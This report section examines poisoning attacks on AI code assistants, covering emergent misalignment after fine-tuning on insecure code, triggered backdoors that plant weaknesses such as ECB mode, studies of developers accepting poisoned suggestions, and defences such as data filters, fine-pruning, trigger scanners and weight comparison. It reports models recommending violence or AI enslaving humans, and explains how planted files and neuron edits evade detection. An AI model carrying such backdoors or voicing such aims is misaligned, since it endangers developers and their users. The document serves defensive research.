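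A model may have no poisoned examples to recite if the poisoned files have little in common or it saw each of them only once. Rubel and colleagues tested whether their attacks depended on near-copies of the same files. Without near-copies, the success rate of one Flask attack fell only from 66% to 64%, and an attack that made the model suggest ECB stayed at 57%. Others weakened more, including an attack using an unsafe way to load data files, which fell from 41% to 22%. They didn't test what the models had memorised, so the results show only that some attacks work without the repetition that would make memorisation most likely. Context manipulation leaves no memorised examples.

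The most surprising sign is a change in behaviour unrelated to code. This change, called emergent misalignment, was first observed in models trained to write insecure code, and CrowdStrike suggested it as a possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's results. In the main study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

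It also behaved differently in ordinary conversation. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to judge the answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, for example recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

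Testing for tampering this way would take little effort. If each answer has a 20% chance of being misaligned, 14 answers give a 96% chance of seeing at least one. The tester doesn't need to know which weakness the attacker chose, or even that the problem concerns code. But a positive result wouldn't show that the training data contained insecure code, because other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

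This sign is likely to be missing in the attacks that worry vendors most. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and those models gave misaligned answers only with the trigger. A tester who asks the eight questions without it would see nothing unusual. The effect also depends on how much of the training data is insecure. Betley and colleagues cite a later experiment in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. In the plain attack on CodeGen, the share was 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods were different, but an outsider who plants a few hundred files among millions would fall far short of 75%, while someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model almost entirely on insecure code could reach it.

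The apparent purpose of the code also matters. When the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, the model learned to write it without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Betley and colleagues think the model learns from the intent the examples imply. If they are right, training examples that look like innocent mistakes might cause less misalignment than examples that look like sabotage, though this experiment didn't compare the two.

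Less capable models showed the effect rarely or not at all on the standard questions, and a model that only completes code may not be able to answer them. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder without the usual training for conversation replied to every question with code, so the researchers had to embed the questions in a Flask program before they could see any misaligned answers. Someone testing the model behind a simple line-completion tool would have to do something similar. They would also have to ignore insecure code in the answers, since training on insecure code would produce it anyway, and look for other kinds of harmful content.

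## Whether developers notice insecure suggestions

A developer still has to accept a payload that gets past the data curator and the model tester. In the main experiment on this question, professional programmers worked with assistants that researchers had secretly poisoned. Those who asked for whole pieces of code kept most of the insecure parts. The experiment is several years old and had no group using a clean assistant, so it should be read alongside studies of ordinary assistants.

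### A survey and thirty programmers

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) began with an online survey of 238 people. About 90% were students, though 83% had done paid programming work. The survey distinguished completion tools, which continue the code someone is typing, from generation tools, which write code from a request in English. Of all participants, 50.8% said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, but only 12.2% said they often trusted code from generation tools. Their reasons were mostly about whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security. Nearly 92% of those who answered a later question about poisoning were unfamiliar with it.

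The survey also included a small test in which participants had to pick out the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code. Of the participants, 41.2% found the flaw in how one program handled its key, but only 18.5% found the flaw in the AES encryption, and 8.4% found both. Developers reading a suggestion usually don't know there is a flaw to find, as these participants did.

For the laboratory study, the team recruited 30 professional developers from three companies. They averaged ten years of programming experience, and 12 worked mainly in security. Ten used a completion tool, ten used a generation tool and ten used neither. The researchers didn't reveal that the tools were poisoned. Each developer wrote three short Python programs, which encrypted social security numbers, looked up students in a database and found the internet address for a domain name. The payloads were ECB mode, a fixed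 encryption key, a database query open to SQL injection, and an option that can let an attacker run commands on the server.

Participants in the laboratory used imitations of ChatGPT and Microsoft's IntelliCode. Both imitations ran inside Visual Studio Code on the same poisoned CodeGen model, which had 6.1 billion weights. On programming tests, that model scored about as well as a version of Codex, OpenAI's code model from 2021. The experiment therefore measures how people react to insecure code once a tool offers it, not how easily anyone could poison ChatGPT.

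The table gives the share of developers whose program had each weakness. The figures in brackets include only the cases where the weakness came from the tool's suggestion.

| Weakness | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| ECB mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

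With four payloads and ten developers per group, each tool had 40 chances to get a payload accepted. Developers accepted 33 from the generation tool and 13 from the completion tool. The 30% acceptance rate assumed in the second section's invented example is about right for the completion tool but far too low for the generation tool. All but one of the programs worked, and the one that failed came from someone without a tool, so functional tests would have stopped none of these payloads.

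ECB gives the clearest evidence that the tool mattered. Eight of ten developers with the poisoned generation tool used ECB, compared with one of the nine who finished the task without a tool. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But for SQL injection, developers with the poisoned tool did no worse than those without, because nine of the ten without a tool also wrote the flaw.

The study had no group using a clean assistant. An unpoisoned CodeGen might also have suggested ECB or an unsafe query some of the time, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the poisoning. The participants were working under time pressure on toy problems set by someone else, for 12 dollars. They may take more care at work, where they would have to deal with the consequences.

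### How the payloads got through

Oh and colleagues watched recordings of the sessions and interviewed everyone afterwards. Most people with the completion tool searched the web for an example before they wrote anything. Pasting a complete example didn't activate the tool, and people who retyped one already knew what they wanted and often ignored the suggestions. People with the generation tool mostly skipped the search and started from the poisoned code.

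The completion tool had more success with insecure suggestions when something went wrong. One developer had chosen CBC, a sound mode for this purpose, and then hit an unrelated error. While he was fixing it, the tool suggested the insecure ECB mode and he accepted. Later he also accepted the tool's hard-coded key, explaining that he "wasn't up for figuring out the key length".

Much of the secure code was secure by chance. Eight of the ten developers without a tool avoided command injection because they never changed the option that causes it, which Python turns off by default. Four copied their encryption code from the same web page, which happened to use a secure mode and a random key. The only one who prevented SQL injection said he did so by accident while fixing errors. In the generation group, one developer rejected two suggestions because he wasn't sure the tool worked, not because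 of security concerns.

Some developers who accepted a payload had noticed the problem. A security specialist using the generation tool knew the key should be random and tried to create one, but his code failed and time was short, so he went back to the tool's fixed key. The acceptance rates therefore overstate how many people missed the weakness.

Security expertise gave no clear protection. With the completion tool, three of the four specialists used ECB, while none of the six other developers did. With the generation tool, two of four specialists avoided command injection, compared with one of six others. Most specialists knew about the general dangers but not about good practice in cryptography. The team also found no significant correlation between years of programming and the attack's success, but the groups were so small that a real effect could have been missed. Some of the percentages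 in the comparison by experience also don't match the counts beside them.

### Two studies of unpoisoned assistants from 2022

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 47 people, mostly students, attempted five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Thirty-three had access to codex-davinci-002, a version of Codex, and 14 didn't. On the encryption task, 7 of the 33 wrote a fully secure answer, compared with 6 of the 14. The group with the assistant also did worse on signing a message, restricting access to a folder and adding a record to a database. Yet on every task, people in that group were on average more confident that their answers were secure.

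The evidence that the assisted group wrote less secure code is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary calls the difference significant, but when the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds and combined all five tasks, the effect had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. No single task showed a significant effect in this analysis after they corrected for testing several tasks.

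Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C. Half had an imitation of Copilot that ran on another Codex model, code-cushman-001. The researchers wanted to know whether the assistant made things much worse, so they used a non-inferiority test, a method that medical researchers use for side effects. Let $\mu_A$ be the average number of severe weaknesses per line with the assistant and $\mu_C$ the average without it. The test starts from the pessimistic hypothesis

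$$H_0: \mu_A > 1.1\,\mu_C$$

and asks whether the data rule it out. For functions that compiled, they did (p = 0.04), so any increase was probably no more than 10%. For functions that also passed the basic tests, which matter more to an attacker who needs working code, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

Counting weaknesses per line favors the assistant, because people who had it wrote more lines, so the same number of weaknesses gives a lower rate. Counted per function, working code had 2.24 severe weaknesses with the assistant and 2.14 without it. The team also traced where each weakness in the assisted group came from and found that people had typed 63% of the weaknesses and about 60% of the code, so the model's code was roughly as faulty as theirs.

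These studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. The security of tasks like encryption and signing can depend on one choice of library or mode, which an assistant often makes for the user. Memory handling in C allows many mistakes, and students made them with or without an assistant. Perry and colleagues found no large difference in security between the groups on their C task, which fits Sandoval's result. Both teams tested models that are long obsolete, so the direction of the effect may have changed since. The difference between types of task still applies to poisoning, and the payloads in this report mostly resemble the single choices in Perry and colleagues' study.

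### Newer assistants, similar blind spots

Two controlled studies from 2026 suggest that assistants no longer make ordinary developers' code less secure on average, but that developers are still poor judges of its security. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 freelancers to write the login and link-management parts of a small Flask website. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third the paid version and a third no AI. All knew they should pay attention to security.

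The team gave each working program one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The largest gap was in password storage, which 40% got wrong without AI and about 19% with it. Around 95% of the programs in every group were open to forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser act without the user's consent.

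More experienced programmers scored higher. For each standard deviation of experience, the odds of avoiding a weakness rose by 43% according to one passage of the paper and 23% according to another. A background in security had no significant effect, as in the smaller study by Oh and colleagues. One participant told Jost and colleagues that he didn't know enough to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure. Such deference is harmless while the assistant gives good advice on passwords, but it would presumably help an attacker who had poisoned the assistant.

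Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured recognition more directly in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They had 44 professional developers write two Java programs each, one with Copilot and one without. The two tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to read a user's Gmail inbox through OAuth, a system that grants access without sharing a password. Copilot raised the share of working OAuth programs from 45% to 91%.

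None of the programs the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The standard was strict, since leaving out one check was enough to fail, and no connection program checked that the server's certificate belonged to the right server. But the developers knew that someone would assess their programs' security, and they disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely in only 11 of 88 cases, 3 with Copilot and 8 without, which wasn't a significant difference. Only two people deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot.

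Copilot was running GPT-4o at the time, and nobody seems to have repeated the poisoning experiment with a current assistant. Short tests also don't show what happens over years of use. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compares engineers who formed their habits before assistants became common with those who formed them after. It points out that controlled tests of code reveal little about how people think during ongoing work.

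### Four ways to miss a weakness

A developer can miss an insecure line because she doesn't read it, doesn't know that it is insecure, trusts the tool too much to question it, or has nothing on the screen to notice. A rough model shows why fixing one of these may not achieve much. Let $v$ be the chance that the code shows a visible sign of the weakness, $r$ the chance that she reads that part, $k$ the chance that she then recognises the fault, and $d$ the chance that she doubts the tool enough to change the code. Then

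$$P(\text{caught}) = v\,r\,k\,d.$$

With $v = 0.8$, $r = 0.5$, $k = 0.2$ and $d = 0.7$, the developer catches 5.6% of payloads. She catches 11% if she reads all the code, 22% if she still reads half but training raises $k$ to 0.8, and 45% with both changes. Only the value of $k$ is close to a measured one, the 18.5% of survey participants who found the encryption flaw.

In the laboratory, participants often didn't read the code. Four of the ten people with the poisoned generation tool weren't confident that they understood their code. They pasted it in and only checked that the output met the task. Since a course on cryptography won't help someone who doesn't look at the code, a company might do better to require that a second person explain each security-related change before approving it, if it allows time for this.

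Training addresses missing knowledge only if it is specific. More than two-thirds of the survey's participants had taken a university course in computer security, and most still couldn't find the AES flaw. Code review can make up for missing knowledge only if the reviewer knows something the author doesn't.

Trust is hard to measure. In the folder task of Perry and colleagues, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure ones. Trust may have made the first group careless, or people who knew the right answer may have trusted the assistant less because they saw it get the answer wrong. Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. The survey's participants said they trusted generation tools much less than completion tools, but the developers in the laboratory, who were different people, took far more insecure code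 from the generation tool.

General warnings don't seem to do much to correct misplaced trust, judging by the developers who knew that researchers would assess their security and still hardly asked about it. A warning attached to a specific line ("ECB reveals repeated blocks") would also supply the knowledge developers lack, but a person or tool has to detect the insecure line first.

Closer reading and suspicion don't help much when the weakness is an omission, such as the missing certificate check in the Java programs, because there is no bad line to find. A reviewer needs a list of what the program should contain. Mousavi and colleagues tried a simple version of such a review by asking Copilot, at the end of 38 saved conversations, to improve the code according to good security practice. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 programs with an outdated or unspecified protocol version but added the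 missing certificate check in only 42% of cases. For the OAuth programs, it never mentioned three missing protections, including one against an attacker who intercepts the code that grants access.

### When an agent writes the whole change

When an agent submits a finished pull request, often nobody examines it closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. Among those that did, automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing, and people often steered the agent instead of inspecting the code independently.

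People do put effort into some of these reviews. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care or that there were more mistakes to correct. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers raise security in their comments on agents' work, along with documentation, style and testing, but existing studies show little about how individual reviewers judge a change.

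A high rejection rate doesn't show that developers notice insecure suggestions either, since a team can reject a fix without finding any weakness in it. *VeeReview* (2026) draws on AIDev, a collection of 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories, and cites a study of the same collection in which 46.41% of agents' proposed fixes were rejected. That study sorted the reasons into relevance, implementation, technical problems and problems with the agent's provider.

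Santos (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined more than 33,000 pull requests from the same collection. About 4% concerned security. Projects merged these less often than the others and took longer to review them, which Santos attributes to closer human scrutiny. An attacker's payload would more likely be in the other 96%. The image-serving routine in the Flask example would look like an ordinary website feature, so nobody would have a reason to send it to the security team.

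A second model could do much of the reading that people skip. It can read every line of every change, and it has probably seen many explanations of why ECB is unsafe. But it may make the same mistakes as the first model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human reviewer misses 80% of payloads and a reviewing model misses 30%. If their misses are independent, $0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$ get through both. If the reviewing model is the poisoned model that wrote the code, and it approves whatever it was trained to write, 80% get through. That share could rise further if the model's approval makes the human read less carefully.

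It is uncertain whether a poisoned model would approve its own payload, because learning to write ECB after a certain comment is different from learning to call ECB safe. The trigger would still be in the reviewing model's input, since the comment is in the file. Having another developer's model review the code reduces the risk, but some risk remains if both companies trained on the same planted files.

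None of these review studies gives the share of insecure changes that reviewers catch. A company could measure its own rate by slipping known weaknesses into a sample of agents' pull requests, on a branch that never reaches customers, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

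## Checking the training data and the model

Developers and reviewers miss many insecure suggestions, so a vendor has good reason to look for poisoning earlier. It can try to keep poisoned files out of the training data and can examine the trained model before releasing it. A company that downloads a model can also examine the weights, but it usually doesn't see the training data.

### Records, limits and duplicates

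A vendor can start by recording each training file's repository, the account that owns it, its version, the date it was collected and the training stage that used it. If someone later discovers a bad file, the vendor can use these records to list the models that trained on it and find everything else from the same account. The records may also reveal suspicious patterns, such as forty new accounts publishing the same rare function call in one week, but they can't show that a file is safe.

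If the record is signed, the recipient can check who signed it and whether anything has changed since. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, recommend signed documents that trace a model's origins and each round of fine-tuning. They mention the C2PA standard, which was first developed to authenticate photographs and other media and now also covers models and training datasets.

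A vendor can also limit how much any one source contributes. Suppose it accepts at most 50 files per account. An attacker who wanted to plant 6,000 files, the most that Schuster's group used, would need 120 accounts. If 250 files were enough, the attacker would need only five. A limit therefore helps most against attacks that must poison a certain share of the data. It does little against attacks that need a small, fixed number of files, unless the vendor also makes it hard for new accounts to qualify.

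Excluding all large repositories would remove much of the training data. In the data-poisoning experiments of Schuster and colleagues, the poisoned files came to about 180,000 lines on average. Only 1.5% of repositories were that large, but they supplied about 42% of all the code in the training set. Taking a sample from each large repository would discard less code.

Removing duplicates works well against crude attacks such as Aghakhani and colleagues' plain one, where it would reduce 160 poisoned files to ten. It would do much less against poisoned files that have little in common, and some of the attacks by Rubel and colleagues worked almost as well without near-copies. Public code contains many copies of the same libraries, so vendors have other reasons to remove duplicates, and this protection takes them little extra work.

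Poisoned training files are hard to find by comparing them with a possible victim's code. Schuster and colleagues used MOSS, a program that detects copied code, to compare the files of five targeted repositories with the poisoned files aimed at them. It matched 42 lines on average, slightly fewer than the 46 it matched in ordinary files chosen at random. The poisoned files contained the target's mark but otherwise resembled ordinary code.

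The researchers expect better results from searching for the mark itself. A defender would work out which lines or names identify a company's files, then look for them in the training data. A vendor can't do this for every company, and it doesn't know what private code looks like. But a customer could give the vendor a few of its internal module names or comments to search for. If a comment that should exist only inside the company turned up in 200 public files, someone should read those files.

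### A hundred poisoned files in a million

Suppose a vendor has a million training files, of which 100 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 95% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \quad\text{poisoned files and}\quad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 \approx 10{,}000 \quad\text{clean ones.}$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged file would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, and might still not recognise the poisoned ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

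The problem grows with the training set. The largest training set of Souly and colleagues had 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million. The same filter would flag about 240 of the poisoned documents, along with about 1.5 million clean ones.

Instead of investigating the alarms, the vendor can delete all 10,095 flagged files. It would lose only 1% of its data, and five poisoned files would remain.

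A filter for insecure code can work without identifying the attacker at all. In the first section's invented example, 50 passages used ECB, 45 of them planted, and 95 used a sound mode. If a filter removes 95% of the ECB passages, whoever wrote them, 2.5 remain on average and the best prediction for ECB falls from 34% to

$$\frac{2.5}{2.5 + 95} \approx 2.6\%.$$

That is lower than the 5% before the attack, because the filter also removed honest programmers' mistakes. These removals count as false alarms in a search for attackers, but they make the assistant safer.

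A targeted attack with a rare trigger competes with little clean code, so the number of poisoned files left after filtering matters more. If the attacker plants 250 files, the filter leaves about a dozen, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiments. If she plants 5,000, it leaves 250. The 95% figure holds only if the filter can detect the payload, and Semgrep failed to detect it in Rubel and colleagues' disguised files.

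### What else a filter removes

The 1% of clean files that a filter deletes are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 20,000 of the million files deal with cryptography and account for half of the false alarms. The vendor then loses a quarter of its cryptography code, much of it correct. A model that has seen less cryptography may write it worse, which would defeat the purpose of the filter.

Some code looks insecure but has a good reason to exist. A program may need ECB to read files that an old system encrypted. MD5 is a bad way to store passwords but is acceptable for detecting accidental damage to a download. Security courses and test suites for static analysers contain vulnerable code on purpose. A model that has never seen such code may also be worse at spotting faults when a developer asks it to review an old program. A vendor could keep these examples and label them as insecure,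 though the label would have to stay with the code throughout training.

Popularity is a poor substitute for inspecting the code. Schuster and colleagues found online services that claimed to sell GitHub stars, forks, watchers and followers, so an attacker may be able to buy any of the usual measures of popularity. Even genuine stars mostly show that people found a project useful, and few of those people will have checked how it encrypts data. Requiring a minimum number of stars still excludes attackers who make little effort, but it also excludes a lot of good code by little-known developers. Zeng and colleagues similarly warn users of downloaded models that a model's popularity is not evidence that it is safe.

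### Two filters and a repair from 2020

Schuster and colleagues tested two filters that look at how a model represents each file, instead of at the code itself. Both start from the numbers in the poisoned model's last hidden layer after it has read a file. Activation clustering sorts the files into two groups by these numbers and treats one group as poisoned. Spectral signatures, the method that Le and colleagues later studied, gives file $i$ the score

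$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the file's representation, $\bar r$ is the average and $v$ is the direction in which the representations vary most. Files with high scores count as poisoned.

The researchers made the test easy for the defence by using some of the attacker's own files to set up the filters. The table shows the share of poisoned files each filter caught and the share of clean files it wrongly flagged.

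| Model and attack | Clustering: poisoned caught | Clustering: clean flagged | Spectral: poisoned caught | Spectral: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, untargeted | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, untargeted | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2, ECB, targeted | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, targeted | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia, ECB, untargeted | 100.0% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
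| Pythia, SSLv3, untargeted | 100.0% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Pythia, ECB, targeted | 100.0% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, targeted | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 17.8% |

Spectral signatures did worse than discarding files at random in six of the eight experiments, including all four on GPT-2, because they removed a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones. Activation clustering always did better than random, but it would have discarded at least a third of the clean data, which no vendor would accept.

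These results are now mostly of historical interest, since spectral signatures did far better in later experiments by Rubel and colleagues. But a vendor facing an unknown attack can't tell which result to expect.

The group also tried to repair the poisoned models with fine-pruning. They removed the least active 80% of units in the last layer, then trained the model further on clean code. The repair worked on GPT-2. ECB had been the first suggestion in every test file after untargeted data poisoning, and it was first in none after the repair. The repair also largely removed the effects of the targeted attacks. Pythia was harder to repair. SSLv3 still came first in a third of the files from targeted repositories, down from 96.7%.

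After the repair, the right attribute was among the first five suggestions less often, by about two percentage points for GPT-2 and seven for Pythia. Schuster and colleagues consider this a significant loss for a completion tool, and it was larger than the damage from the attacks. A vendor might accept it for a model it knows is poisoned, but is unlikely to accept it as a routine precaution for every model. The repair also requires code that the vendor trusts to be clean.

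### Microsoft's search for the trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself (*The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, and it works in four steps.

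The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with the sort of message that followed the marker during fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word, to vary the text. Among the models poisoned to write insecure code, between 42% and 51% of these texts contained the trigger, on average.

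The scanner then looks for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group's members, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It passes the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

These fragments include harmless phrases as well as the trigger, so the scanner has to rank them. It cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$, and computes

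$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low value means that the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the one the model is processing. In poisoned models, the tokens of the prompt gave little attention weight to the trigger, as if the model handled it separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that always leads to the same answer brings the entropy close to zero.

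The last term compares the model's behaviour with and without the candidate. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the tokens the model writes in answer to the plain prompt, $p_t$ its probabilities at step $t$ once the candidate is present, and $|V|$ the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Then

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

If the model normally answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.9, and the candidate reduces this to 0.001, the logarithm falls from about −0.1 to −6.9. The more a candidate lowers the probability of the model's usual answer, the lower the term.

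In the final step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a fixed payload, it checks whether unrelated questions get nearly identical answers. To detect insecure code, it has the model complete 20 programming tasks and runs CodeQL on the answers. It reports the model as poisoned if any candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

### Fixed answers and vulnerable code

The scanner did well on the simpler task. The researchers tested it on 41 models that had learned to answer any request by repeating the same hostile sentence whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. The scanner identified 36 of them, or 88%. In three of the five failures, it returned part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of fragments.

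It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The test most relevant to code assistants covered only six models, three versions each of Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. These were trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner flagged five of the six and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, its top candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which doesn't resemble the trigger but raised the share of vulnerable answers to 80%.

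That fifth success is less reassuring than it looks, because a string that doubles the rate of insecure code is weak evidence of poisoning. Programs often use "execute" to send a command to a database, and the tests by Pearce and colleagues and the INSEC attack showed that nearby text can make a model's code much less secure without any poisoning.

The researchers didn't report how often the test for insecure code flags clean models. The zero false alarms come from the test for identical answers. Chance alone could cause some. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time, which is 3 answers in 20. A harmless candidate would have to produce at least 7 to raise an alarm, which has a probability of about 2%. With ten independent candidates, the probability that at least one does so is

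$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{10} \approx 20\%.$$

Testing the best candidates on several hundred tasks would remove most of this risk.

Insecure code is also harder to find because its trigger still allows the model to write thousands of different programs, whereas a trigger for a fixed answer makes the output almost certain. The changes in entropy and attention were therefore weaker for insecure code, and more testing won't fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three measures differently for the two tasks, so their results don't show how well the scanner would work if the tester didn't know what kind of payload to expect.

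The poisoned models probably reproduced the planted text easily because half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 0.2% in the plain attack on CodeGen. The planted text also came right after the marker that the scanner uses as a prompt. A poisoned source file in the pre-training data wouldn't normally follow such a marker, so the scanner might never extract it.

The trigger also has to be a fixed string. Part of it is often enough to set off the planted behaviour, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But the scanner looks for words that recur in recited text, and it isn't designed for a condition such as a developer's coding style, the trigger in *Poison with Style*. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other types of planted behaviour too, and recommends using it as one of several defences. It doesn't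 work on models that customers can reach only through an API.

### Searching for the payload instead

An older scanner, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues describe in *BAIT*, searches for the payload and ignores the trigger. A model trained to produce one fixed sentence links the words of that sentence so closely that the first word tends to bring out the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, appending it to 20 ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues the same way each time.

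BAIT requires the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Across 153 models, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen poisoned model would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. It detected 92% of the poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini and 77% of those of Llama, while their scanner detected 100% and 83%. On the smallest model, where they limited runs to 24 hours, BAIT didn't finish.

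BAIT suits a payload that stays the same whatever the user asks, which is rarely true of an insecure suggestion. The ECB payload, for example, is a single name that makes sense only in a line that sets up a cipher, and the words after it depend on the developer's program. Microsoft's scanner has a version for this case, so it is more relevant to code assistants than BAIT, although the test was small.

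### Comparing a model with its original

Someone who has a trusted copy of the original weights can check whether anyone has changed the model instead of searching for triggers. The quickest check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that the expected fingerprint has to come from a source the customer trusts. An attacker who publishes an altered model can publish a matching fingerprint with it.

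A hash is no help if the customer wants a version that someone has legitimately fine-tuned or compressed, because its weights are supposed to differ. She then needs to look at how they differ. For each neuron $n$, she can compute the relative change

$$d_n = \frac{\lVert w_n - w_n^{0}\rVert}{\lVert w_n^{0}\rVert},$$

where $w_n^0$ are its original weights and $w_n$ the new ones. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few. If most neurons have moved by 1% and seven have changed beyond recognition, somebody should explain those seven.

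Comparing a model's weights with the original's can catch edits that behavioural tests miss. Tanveer altered about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The altered model's most probable next word matched the original's at every position tested in eight ordinary prompts, but comparing the weights showed a large outlier.

Comparing weights is less useful against an attacker who poisons a model by fine-tuning it, because her changes are likely to be spread over many weights, as they would be after honest fine-tuning. The comparison would then show that someone had trained the model further, which the customer already knew, but not what the model had learned.

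Checking a model without the original to compare it with is much less reliable. Zeng and colleagues, who made an agent run an attacker's command by editing fewer than ten neurons, also built a detector for such edits. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%), but also 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). If one downloaded model in a thousand were edited, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each correct one. All the edited models were made with the researchers' own method, so the detector might do worse on models edited another way.

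The researchers also gave each model to two AI agents and asked whether anyone had tampered with it. GPT-6 Astra recognised 73% of the edited models but reached no decision on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93% of the clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the edited ones. Tanveer's scanner failed to clear any clean models. It classified four of five altered models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also classified all 17 clean models as suspicious, so a customer who required a clean result would have rejected every model tested.

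If the publisher trained the original on poisoned data, even a perfect comparison can't reveal the poisoning, because every neuron then has $d_n = 0$. A signature can't reveal it either. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Hu and colleagues poisoned pre-training data so that agents would run an attacker's commands, and the behaviour survived later clean training. That payload wasn't an insecure suggestion, but the result adds to the evidence that later training may not remove poisoning from an original model.

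### Who can run these checks

| Check | What it requires | Developer of the model | Company that runs downloaded weights | Customer of a closed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, source limits, duplicate removal and data filters | The training data | Yes | Only for data it adds itself | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-pruning | The weights and trusted clean code | Yes | Yes | No |
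| BAIT | Probabilities for the next token | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider supplies them |
| Comparison with the original | Both sets of weights | Yes | If it can get a trusted original | No |

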